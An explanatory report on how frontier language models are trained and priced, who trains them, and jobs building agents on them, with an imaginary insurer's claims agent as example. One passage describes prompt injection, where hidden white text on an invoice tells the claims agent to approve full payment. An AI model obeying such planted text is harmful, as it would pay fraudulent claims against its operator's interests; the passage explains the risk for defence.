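# Why few companies train frontier AI models, and where the jobs building with language models are

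## How a language model is made, sold and built into products

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. With the right training, it can hold a conversation, write software or work through an office task. A handful of organisations train frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable available at the time. Many more companies build products with them. One such company, an imaginary insurer that wants software to process its claims, is the running example here.

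### From raw text to a trained model

A language model contains a neural network, which is made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. Weights make up nearly all of the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Large models have more than a trillion parameters. Training starts with random values and gradually adjusts them to fit examples better.

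Before training a model, developers and data workers collect material from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out harmful content, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts. Software then cuts the text into tokens, pieces that are often only part of a word.

Pre-training is the first and broadest training stage, in which the model learns to predict this text. The network receives a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. If p is the probability it assigned to the token that followed, the error at that position is −log p. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The training program adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Predicting insurance letters well requires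 some grasp of both grammar and insurance, which is roughly why such a simple exercise produces broad ability. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it.

Post-training turns the base model into a useful assistant or agent. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specific dataset, such as several thousand good answers for the model to imitate. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rewards the better ones, and the training program changes the parameters to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The score can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

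Imitation usually comes before reinforcement, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, though developers of strong models often repeat the cycle. DeepSeek fine-tuned its R1 model on a small set of worked reasoning examples, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned it again on its own best outputs, and then applied reinforcement learning again. Many developers now also add a mid-training stage between pre-training and post-training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) lists several coding models that were trained at this stage on hundreds of billions of tokens of long, agent-style material. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes pre-training on 7.1 trillion tokens, then mid-training on about 100 billion tokens of science and reasoning material, then post-training.

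Developers measure a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The final training run is the one that produces a released model. R&D compute includes final training runs, experiments, synthetic data generation and the training of models that are never released. A training cost figure can cover either the final run or all R&D compute, so two figures are comparable only if they cover the same thing.

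### Running the model and selling access to it

Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. The model computes one token, adds it to the text, and computes the next. Reasoning models produce many intermediate tokens before the answer, so they need more computation to run. Inference doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model doesn't retain a claim that the insurer sends today, although a provider could store the text and train on it later. Some of the teams interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) prohibit this by contract.

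A developer can sell access to a model through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to it. The parameters stay on machines the developer controls, and customers pay according to the number of tokens they send and receive. The developer can instead publish an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Anyone who downloads the model needs chips and people to run it, and the developer cannot recall the downloaded copies.

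The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes the model GPT-5 from the product ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters.

Two companies trained Composer 2, a model inside the Cursor programming tool. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 and released its weights. Cursor compared several base models and picked this one. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company then trained it further on data that was mostly code and applied reinforcement learning on tasks that imitate real sessions in its product. The rewards covered working habits as well as correct code. For example, the model lost reward for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. Cursor now runs the finished model for its customers, who see its suggested changes in their files.

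### The layers of the industry

*Global giants in the AI supply chain*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin by Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), divides the industry into five layers. The first is computing power. Nvidia designs the processors and TSMC manufactures them. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often measure their capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The second layer is the data centres and clouds that companies such as Amazon and Microsoft rent out. The third is data and the tools for preparing it. The fourth is model developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The fifth is applications, the products and internal systems built on models. This layer includes Cursor's editor and will include the insurer's claims system.

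The largest companies work in several layers. Alphabet, Google's parent, designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells applications. Frost and colleagues found that the listed American giants worked in about two of the five layers on average in the early 2000s and now work in three or four. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little in chips or clouds, but they are building capacity in both through partnerships and investment deals. Cursor is an application company, but it also changes a model's parameters. For someone choosing an employer, the layer a team works in is a better guide than the company's name.

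### What the insurer has to build

Claims reach the insurer as forms, photographs, repair invoices and letters. A claims handler checks the policy, decides whether it covers the loss, looks for signs of fraud and sets an amount. The insurer wants an agent to do most of this. An agent is a model run in a loop that uses tools and takes several steps towards a goal. The insurer buys access to a frontier model through an API, which gives it a very capable text service that isn't yet connected to anything the company owns.

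The insurer still needs a harness, the code around a model that supplies context, runs tools, keeps state and enforces limits. To process a single claim, the harness might send the model the claim, a set of instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns a request in a fixed format, such as one to look up a policy number. The harness checks that the request is allowed, queries the policy database, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. The model may then request the weather records for the day of the loss, or earlier claims from the same address. The loop ends when the model produces a recommendation or the harness reaches its limit on steps. The model only outputs text, so ordinary code written by the insurer's engineers reads any records and moves any money.

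Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven agents, nearly all of them for programming, and found the same seven parts: the loop, the connection to the model, the tools, memory, safety and permissions, coordination between agents, and ways for users to add features. The smallest harness, at roughly 100 lines, leaves out coordination. It scores in the same range on a standard coding test as systems a thousand times its size, though they run different models. The extra code in the large systems handles tasks such as permissions, recovery from failures and cost management. An insurer that pays out on an agent's advice presumably needs more of this code than a programmer does.

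Insurers have built such systems. In July 2025 Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia to handle claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food spoiled in a power cut. Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* describes seven agents with separate duties. One plans the work and another oversees data security. Four more verify the cover, match the claim to a weather event, check for fraud and calculate the payment. The last writes a summary for a member of staff, who decides on the payment. The agents finish in under five minutes. In January 2026 Allianz announced that it was developing agents with Anthropic for motor and health claims too.

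The insurer does not need to train a language model for any of this, and most teams in its position do not train one. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 14 used models exactly as the developer supplied them. Teams said that fine-tuning takes a lot of work and that they have to repeat it when the underlying model changes. One of the 20 systems obtains insurance approval for medical treatment by following a fixed sequence of looking up the coverage, reviewing the medical necessity and identifying risks. The interviews date from 2025 and models have improved a great deal since, so teams may now allow their agents more freedom. Several teams also had difficulty connecting agents to old company systems, a problem that depends less on the quality of the model.

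Much of the insurer's project is familiar software work, with databases, access rights and logs. The unfamiliar part is the model, which may give two different answers to the same claim and whose reasoning engineers cannot check line by line like code. They therefore depend on evaluations, which are repeatable tests of how well a model or application does a defined task. The insurer could take 500 closed claims on which experienced handlers agree, run the agent on all of them and count the mistakes. If the agent keeps overlooking an exclusion for slow leaks, an engineer might make the harness fetch the exclusions page every time, or route all water claims to a person, and then run the test again. Live results are a poor substitute for these tests because the agent's mistakes may only come to light later, as financial losses or delayed approvals.

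A dishonest claimant could also add a line in white type to a repair invoice, telling the agent to approve the full amount. This is an example of prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text in a document, web page or message as an instruction. A conventional claims program would only store the line as data.

### Who does the work

Job titles in this field are loosely defined, and companies use them differently. The most useful question to ask about any of these jobs is whether the work changes a model's parameters.

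| Title | Usual employer | Does the job change a model's parameters? |
|---|---|---|
| Research scientist | Model developer | Yes, by devising and testing training methods |
| Research engineer | Model developer | Yes, by building and running the training |
| Machine-learning engineer | Any company with enough data | Often, but mostly in small, specialised models |
| Infrastructure engineer | Model developer, cloud company or large user | Not directly; the job keeps the machines and shared services working |
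| AI engineer | Application company or in-house team | Seldom |
| Forward-deployed engineer | Model developer or other vendor | Seldom |

A research scientist spends the week on experiments. OpenAI's *Research Scientist* posting describes looking for simple ideas that still work at large scale, and its *Researcher, Synthetic RL* posting adds designing experiments and analyzing how models learn. For example, a scientist might train several small models with different reward schemes, compare the results, and argue with colleagues about whether the best scheme would still work in a larger training run.

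The research engineer's work is closer to operations. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)* role covers hardware faults, networking problems, monitoring dashboards and experiments to make training faster. During launches the team is on call, sometimes on evenings and weekends. Anthropic looks for people who want to split their time about equally between research and engineering.

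Infrastructure engineers build the systems that both of them rely on. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes data loading that keeps pace with the chips, checkpoints that let an interrupted run resume, and services that monitor the health of training and inference machines. Insurers employ people for related work on a smaller scale. The Hartford's *AI Platform Engineer (Google Cloud Platform)* builds shared AI services for teams in areas such as underwriting and actuarial work.

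Machine-learning engineer is an older title. At an insurer, this person might train a model on past claims to flag likely fraud, put it into service and retrain it when its accuracy drops. The job overlaps with newer ones. For example, one role advertised by PURE Insurance includes model training, agents and language-model applications.

An AI engineer is a software engineer who builds products from existing models and seldom trains them. For *So You Want to Be an AI Engineer?*, the investment firm Heavybit read 31 job postings and concluded that "the job isn't training models." At the insurer, an AI engineer might spend a week reading the claims that the agent got wrong, rewriting instructions, connecting another database and adding cases to the evaluation. Searching for "AI engineer" can miss these jobs. Heavybit found that OpenAI and Anthropic don't use the title, although both employ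 people who do this work. The insurer Travelers advertises for a *Senior Software Engineer – AI Agents & Harnesses*, and the claims manager Sedgwick for a *Senior Applied & Agentic AI Engineer*.

A vendor sends a forward-deployed engineer into a customer's organisation to make the product work there. If the insurer sold health cover, OpenAI might send it the engineer described in its posting *Forward Deployed Engineer (FDE), Healthcare*. That engineer studies how staff handle claims, connects the model to the claims system, agrees with the customer on tests and human review, builds in privacy safeguards and hands the system over. Up to half the job can be travel. OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer* posting also includes reporting to the research and product teams, so experience at one customer can influence later models. In *Forward Deployed Engineers and the Future of AI Engineering*, Andrew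 Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, traces the role to the software company Palantir about two decades ago. He also warns that engineers from one vendor tend to tie a customer's processes to that vendor's product, when a rival's model may be the better choice a year later.

The insurer can finish building its claims agent without hiring a research scientist, but the agent depends on a model that only a few organisations could have made. This report explains why so few organisations train such models and where everyone else who works with them finds jobs.

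## Estimating what a frontier model costs to train

Two published figures for the cost of building large language models, $5.6 million and $5 billion, are both reasonable because they measure different things. The $5.6 million is the value of the chip time in a single final training run by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The $5 billion is an estimate of everything OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. Four numbers are enough to estimate the cost of a final run. The rest of the spending is harder to estimate, and the best evidence comes from the documents that companies publish when they sell shares to the public.

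### The formula and its four inputs

Denain and Wu (2026) use a short formula to estimate the cost of a training run in dollars in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They wrote the paper for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power and money behind AI.

**Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour**

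The part in brackets is the number of useful operations one chip performs in an hour (3,600 seconds). Dividing the run's total FLOP by that number gives chip-hours. A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour, so a thousand chips working for a day use 24,000 chip-hours.

The total FLOP is often the hardest input to find. When a developer does not publish it, analysts commonly estimate it by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, and then by six. They use six because, for each token, the network performs roughly two operations per parameter to make its prediction and four more to work out how to adjust its parameters. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, so the estimate should include only that fraction.

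An estimate based on pre-training tokens alone now tends to be too low. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of all training compute, according to an article by Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. Developers have since shifted more compute to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, and they seldom publish token counts for either.

Peak FLOP per second comes from the chip's specification. It is 9.89 × 10¹⁴, or nearly a million billion, for an Nvidia H100 working with 16-bit numbers. The H800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, has the same peak but slower connections to other chips. The usual mistake is to overlook that some models are trained with 8-bit numbers, which are less exact but faster to process. For those models, Denain and Wu raise the peak to 1.513 × 10¹⁵. Using the 16-bit peak instead overstates the chip-hours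 by about half, if utilisation stays the same.

Utilisation is the share of the peak that the chips achieve in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and one faulty machine can hold up thousands. Denain and Wu assume 0.15 to 0.35 for pre-training and fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning is less efficient, because the model spends much of the run generating attempts. For this they assume 0.05 to 0.20 in their main text and 0.01 to 0.10 in their appendix, which suggests how uncertain the input is.

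The price of a chip-hour depends on the buyer. Denain and Wu use $1.50 to $3.00. A company that rents a few chips for a week will probably pay more per hour than one that rents thousands for several years. For a company that owns its chips, the hourly price is a stand-in for the cost of wear, electricity and the building.

### Two worked cases

We can estimate the cost of two training runs, one of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and one of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which can represent a large frontier run. Both estimates assume the H100's peak 16-bit speed, a utilisation of 0.35 and a price of $2 an hour per chip. At that utilisation, one chip performs about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour.

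| | Smaller run | Larger run |
|---|---|---|
| Total FLOP | 3 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Chip-hours at 0.35 utilisation | 2.4 million | 400 million |
| Cost at $2 an hour | $4.8 million | $800 million |
| Cost at 0.35 utilisation and $1.50 an hour | $3.6 million | $600 million |
| Cost at 0.15 utilisation and $3 an hour | $17 million | $2.8 billion |

A cluster of 2,000 chips would finish the smaller run in about 50 days, while the larger run would take 100,000 chips five and a half months.

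The last two rows use the ends of Denain and Wu's ranges. The most expensive combination costs almost five times as much as the cheapest for the same number of FLOP. A utilisation of 0.35 is at the top of their range, so the $4.8 million and $800 million estimates are closer to the low end than to the middle. This kind of estimate is precise enough to distinguish a $5 million run from an $800 million one, but not a $600 million run from a $900 million one.

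### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered

The smaller case is close to a real model, DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives an unusually full account of the computing used to train it. The final run took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which cost $5.576 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters on each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The formula converts that to 2.6 million chip-hours, about 5% below the published count. The match is partly luck, because the formula uses too low a peak and too high a utilisation for this model, and these errors cancel out. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, but the formula uses the 16-bit peak. With Denain and Wu's 8-bit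 peak, the published chip-hours imply a utilisation of about 0.22 instead of 0.35.

DeepSeek said its $5.6 million figure leaves out its earlier research and its experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Because the figure is based on rented chip-hours, it also leaves out salaries and the price of buying a cluster. The $5.6 million would only pay to repeat the final run, and only for a team that already had the data, the code and the settings that worked. A director at the insurer who saw only that figure might think training a strong model costs less than a new claims system.

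### How costs grew up to 2023

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful history of training costs, but it is now more than two years old. It covers 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute at its release. The cost of a final training run grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), doubling about every nine months.

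Their preferred method treats hardware as an asset that loses value. A cluster is still useful after a run ends, so the run should bear only the value the cluster lost in the meantime. Cottier and colleagues tied that loss to the pace at which newer chips improve, which works out at about 28% a year. Their formula is:

**Training cost ≈ value of each chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32**

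There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which the hardware loses value, in the form used in the formula. Each chip's value includes its share of the servers and network cables. Under this formula, a three-month run on new hardware costs about 8% of the hardware's purchase price, plus electricity.

For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, the method gives $40 million. That figure is the better guide to whether a model can earn back its cost, but the money a newcomer needs before starting is closer to the $800 million it would have cost to buy the hardware. Up-front costs have since grown. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. By comparison, the final training run of Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model of 2023, drew an estimated 35 megawatts, or 3.5% of a gigawatt, according to *How much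 does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a shorter account of the same research.

As a check, Cottier and colleagues also multiplied chip-hours by historical cloud prices, much as the worked cases do. This gave a similar growth rate, 2.5-fold a year, but costs about twice as high on average. Large developers usually own their chips or negotiate private rates, so they pay less than public cloud prices. That is a reason to treat the $800 million in the larger worked case as a rental value. A developer with its own data centres might record a cost closer to $400 million for the same run.

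For GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of the experiments and the researchers. Hardware made up 47–64% of the total, research staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. The staff figure is the least certain. They started from the contributors named on each model's paper, assumed for most of the models that a typical contributor had spent about a fifth of their time on that model, and used a median yearly pay of $330,000 including stock. Without the stock, staff fall to 19–33% of the total. Across the larger set of models, where the estimates cover only hardware and energy, AI chips accounted for 44% of the cost on average, the rest of the servers for 29% and the network that links them for 17%.

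### Estimates for the newest models

Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Known estimates have grown more slowly than that. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the record cost of a training run, using Epoch AI's data up to July 2026. The record is in the hundreds of millions of dollars at 2023 prices. It has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, which would put it at around $400 million. That rise is closer to a doubling each year than to growth of 2.4-fold a year, which would have produced an 18-fold rise over the same period.

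This slowdown is uncertain because the database has cost estimates for only some models, and Epoch AI could revise the record upwards as it adds more. A developer that publishes neither its token count nor its chip-hours might have spent more without appearing on the chart. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave some reason to suspect this when he said in 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. But he may have been counting differently, for example by including failed attempts or using rental prices.

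For the models of late 2026, a fair estimate for the most expensive final training runs is a few hundred million dollars by the depreciation method, and perhaps twice that at rental prices. A more precise estimate for a particular model requires a FLOP estimate, and is still subject to the spread shown in the table of worked cases.

### Why the final run is a small part of the bill

Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs with the cost of all R&D compute at OpenAI and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

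| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | R&D compute per $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $10 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $8 |

MiniMax and Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on R&D compute. Neither disclosed the cost of its final runs, so Denain and Wu estimated it with the formula. They took the FLOP of each released model from Epoch AI's database, or estimated a range where the database had no firm number. Because companies pay for computing some months before a model comes out, Denain and Wu matched each period's spending with the models released one quarter later. They counted a base model only once, even if the company also released a fine-tuned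 version. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate that about $500 million of the $5 billion went to final runs for released models such as GPT-4.5.

Denain and Wu ran the calculation 50,000 times to see how much the uncertain inputs could change the result. Each time, they drew a utilisation and a price at random from their ranges and applied the same pair to every model. This assumes that conditions were similar across a company's training runs, so errors in the cost estimates for different runs don't cancel out.

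These estimates have wide margins of error. MiniMax's video generator, Hailuo 02, cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million to train. If final runs made up 22.6% of MiniMax's R&D spending, they cost about $32 million in total, which is less than the top of the range for Hailuo 02 alone. Without the Hailuo models, the final-run share falls to about 12%, with a 90% confidence interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That share is probably too low, because Denain and Wu removed Hailuo from the final runs but could not remove its experiments from the R&D total. Z.ai's disclosed figure covers fees to outside computing suppliers but not hardware that it owns, so its true R&D spending may be higher and its final-run share lower.

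The shares also measure spending, not computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments because jobs fail or wait for someone to fix the code, so a dollar spent on experiments probably buys fewer FLOP than a dollar spent on final training.

The finding that final runs used a minority of R&D compute seems reliable for all three companies, because it would hold even if any of the shares were off by a factor of two. The differences between the companies are much less certain. A developer that follows others should need fewer experiments, so final runs should make up a larger share of its compute. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's does not.

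These ratios are much larger than Cottier and colleagues allowed for experiments. They assumed that developing a model took between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final run, based mainly on GPT-3, OPT-175B and an open model called BLOOM. Denain and Wu's shares imply 4 to 10 times. Part of the gap exists because a company's yearly R&D includes basic research and abandoned models unrelated to the one it releases. Experiments may also have taken a growing share since those older models, but three companies are too few to tell.

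For the worked cases, the ratios imply roughly $25 million to $58 million of R&D compute for a final run worth $5.6 million, and roughly $3.5 billion to $8.3 billion for one worth $800 million. Neither range is an estimate for a particular company, because the ratio will vary with how many models a developer releases in a year.

### Yearly budgets

Anthropic has the best public accounts of any frontier developer because it plans to sell shares. It spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. That was 58% of its revenue, up from 48% in the previous quarter. It spent $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending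 is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the latest rate of compute spending at close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023.

These totals include inference, so they are not training budgets. For 2025, Epoch AI relied on press reports that put Anthropic's spending at $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference, and counted all of the training money as R&D compute. For the first half of 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports from the company's own filing that most of the $8.9 billion went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers.

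That split allows a check on the estimates for single runs. If somewhat more than half of the $8.9 billion was R&D compute, Anthropic spent at least $4.5 billion on it in six months. If final runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of that, together they would have cost roughly $430 million to $1 billion, which is consistent with individual runs costing hundreds of millions. This is only a consistency check, because nobody has published the share of R&D compute that Anthropic actually spends on final runs.

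Pay is now a small expense compared with computing. Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on personnel in the third quarter, about 15% of its combined spending on pay and compute. Cottier and colleagues found a higher share for research staff alone, but their totals excluded the cost of serving customers. Pay's share is small because computing costs have grown so large, not because salaries are low. Almost two-thirds of the $1.711 billion was stock-based pay, and the total was more than three times that of a year earlier.

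The average price Anthropic paid for a chip-hour very probably also rose during 2026. It bought $5.0 billion of its third-quarter compute under short-term commitments, which Anthropic said in its filing cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity on multi-year contracts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that this was the main reason Anthropic gave for its $567 million operating loss, after a profit in the previous quarter. Revenue per dollar of compute fell from just over $2 to $1.72, partly because Anthropic cut prices for customers.

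If the price rises from $2 to $3 an hour, the cost of training the same model in the larger worked case rises from $800 million to $1.2 billion. But one buyer's bill is weak evidence about the whole market, and the pressure on prices may already be easing. Late in the year, a headline in The Information, a technology news site, reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. The formula therefore gives a better estimate with a price from the month of the training run and for the type of contract the developer had.

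OpenAI's accounts are less complete. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* reported in 2025 that OpenAI's cloud computing bill for the year was on course to exceed $15 billion. According to Epoch AI, the company has committed to spending roughly three times as much on compute in 2026, about $50 billion. That figure covers both training and inference. The 9.6% share is not a reliable way to estimate how much of it will go to final runs, because that share was a fraction of R&D compute alone and dates from 2024.

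Other large figures for OpenAI measure something other than the cost of training a model. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, reports total spending of $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, but that spending includes costs other than computing. The $45 billion in The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) is the expected gap between the cash coming in and the cash going out.

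The largest figures in the news are multi-year commitments and plans. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 to expect a compute bill of around $600 billion, and by July it had raised that figure to $856 billion in its own presentation (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Much of this money would pay for running models for customers, and both companies are counting on future revenue to cover the spending.

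## Counting the organisations that train models

The number of organisations that train frontier models ranges from three to about twenty, depending on the criterion. An organisation might count because it releases notable models, has used a certain amount of training compute, has models among the most capable, or is among those with the most chips. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic meet all four criteria, while most of the others meet only some.

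### Notable releases

The broadest count is in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). It covers 95 notable models from 2025. Companies made 87 of them, companies and universities made five together, and a university made one without a company. OpenAI released 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11 and Anthropic 7, which is about half of the total. Elon Musk's xAI released five, and DeepSeek, LG's research arm and Tsinghua University released four each. Another dozen organisations, including Meta, ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Nvidia, released between one and three each.

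Epoch AI's staff choose the models by hand. A model can qualify by advancing the state of the art, attracting many citations or having historical importance. Epoch AI has also admitted models that had more than a million monthly users or cost more than a million dollars to develop. The cost threshold is low, since even DeepSeek's famously cheap final training run cost over five times as much. The database covers more than language models, including video generators such as OpenAI's Sora.

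Stanford HAI warns that the list is not a census. It used a copy of the database from 12 February 2026, and Epoch AI keeps adding older models, so the small drop from 98 models in 2024 to 95 in 2025 may disappear from the data. Some joint models also seem to appear more than once in the chart by organisation, which shows nine models for universities although only six came from a university or a partnership between a university and a company.

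The ranking partly reflects how often a company releases models. Meta and the University of Illinois are tied at three models each, but this is little evidence of which of them could train a frontier model. The finding that universities working alone are nearly absent from the list is much more reliable, because no plausible correction would close a gap of 87 to one.

### Training compute

A minimum amount of training compute is a stricter test. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 models above that level, from 12 developers. Seven were American: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Inflection. ByteDance, Huawei and Z.ai were Chinese, and the other two were France's Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco. DeepSeek was not among the 12, because the model that made it one of the best-known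 developers in the world, V3, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold.

Only two models on that list, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10²⁶), had estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI called the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative and thought anything from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ was likely. Eight more models, all from OpenAI and Google, had no numerical estimate. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI often infers the compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, which can easily move a model across a threshold.

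In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected 10 models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The researchers first projected the size of the largest training run from trends in investment, chip performance per dollar and the length of runs. They then projected how many notable models would come out each year and spread them over training run sizes according to the historical pattern. They counted a base model and its post-trained versions as one model, as with DeepSeek's V3 and R1. With more cautious or more aggressive assumptions, the figure for the start of 2027 ranges from about 10 to about 80.

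There is no firm count for late 2026 to compare with the projection. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is no longer a great expense for the largest developers, so the true number has very probably risen well above two, but no one knows whether it is now 15 or 40. At a utilisation of 0.35 and $2 per chip-hour, such a run costs about $160 million. xAI could have finished one in under a week with all the chips it was using at the end of 2025. But the same run would have cost more than MiniMax spent on all of its R&D compute in the year to September 2025.

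Any fixed threshold also becomes easier to pass as chips improve and budgets grow. An alternative is to count the models trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Epoch AI found a median of three such models a year since 2010, and its central projection for 2030 is 11. Hundreds of models could exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by then, with only a few near the frontier. This relative measure is closer to what people usually mean when they call frontier training rare.

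### Capability

Some developers get more capable models out of their compute than others. The strongest public models in late 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta and xAI have more chips than almost anyone else, but their models are not at the very top.

A larger group of developers, mostly Chinese, is behind the leaders, and many of them publish their models' weights. Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek are the best known. Others come from outside the AI industry. Meituan, a food-delivery company, built a model with 1.6 trillion parameters and claimed to have trained it entirely on Chinese-made chips, according to Fortune (2026). At one point in July 2026, Chinese companies made all five of the most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between models. Usage depends heavily on price and isn't a measure of ability.

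Analysts measure how far open-weight models lag by taking the best one's score and finding how many months earlier a closed model reached it. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many tests of ability into one score. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were four months behind on average. The gap was eight points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

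Other published lags are longer, but most of them cover a single skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of 6 to 7 months for cyber skills in October 2026, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model in that area, and about 7 months for a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The UK's AI Security Institute put the lag in cyber skills at 4 to 7 months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT), cites an Epoch AI figure that Chinese models trail the leading American ones by about 7 months, counting models whether or not their weights are public.

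These numbers, put in order of date, are weak evidence that the lag doubled in a year. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in general ability was about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, a small change for such a rough measure. The later, longer lags come from narrower tests. The general lag may have grown since May, but a cyber score can't show whether it has.

All of these figures describe the best open-weight model, so a typical one is further behind. They also compare only models that outsiders can test, so the true lag is longer if a developer is keeping a stronger model to itself.

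### Computing power

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated how much computing power the five largest American developers were using at the end of 2025. The totals cover research, training and inference.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
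| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The quality of the evidence varies a lot between companies. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI used the power needs of Nvidia's hardware to estimate how many chips that could run. As a check, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending by plausible chip prices and got a broadly similar answer. Most of xAI's chips are in two well-documented data centres in Memphis. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI has a fair idea of how much computing power the parent company owns but has to guess how much of it the AI laboratory gets. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the rest with services such as recommendations.

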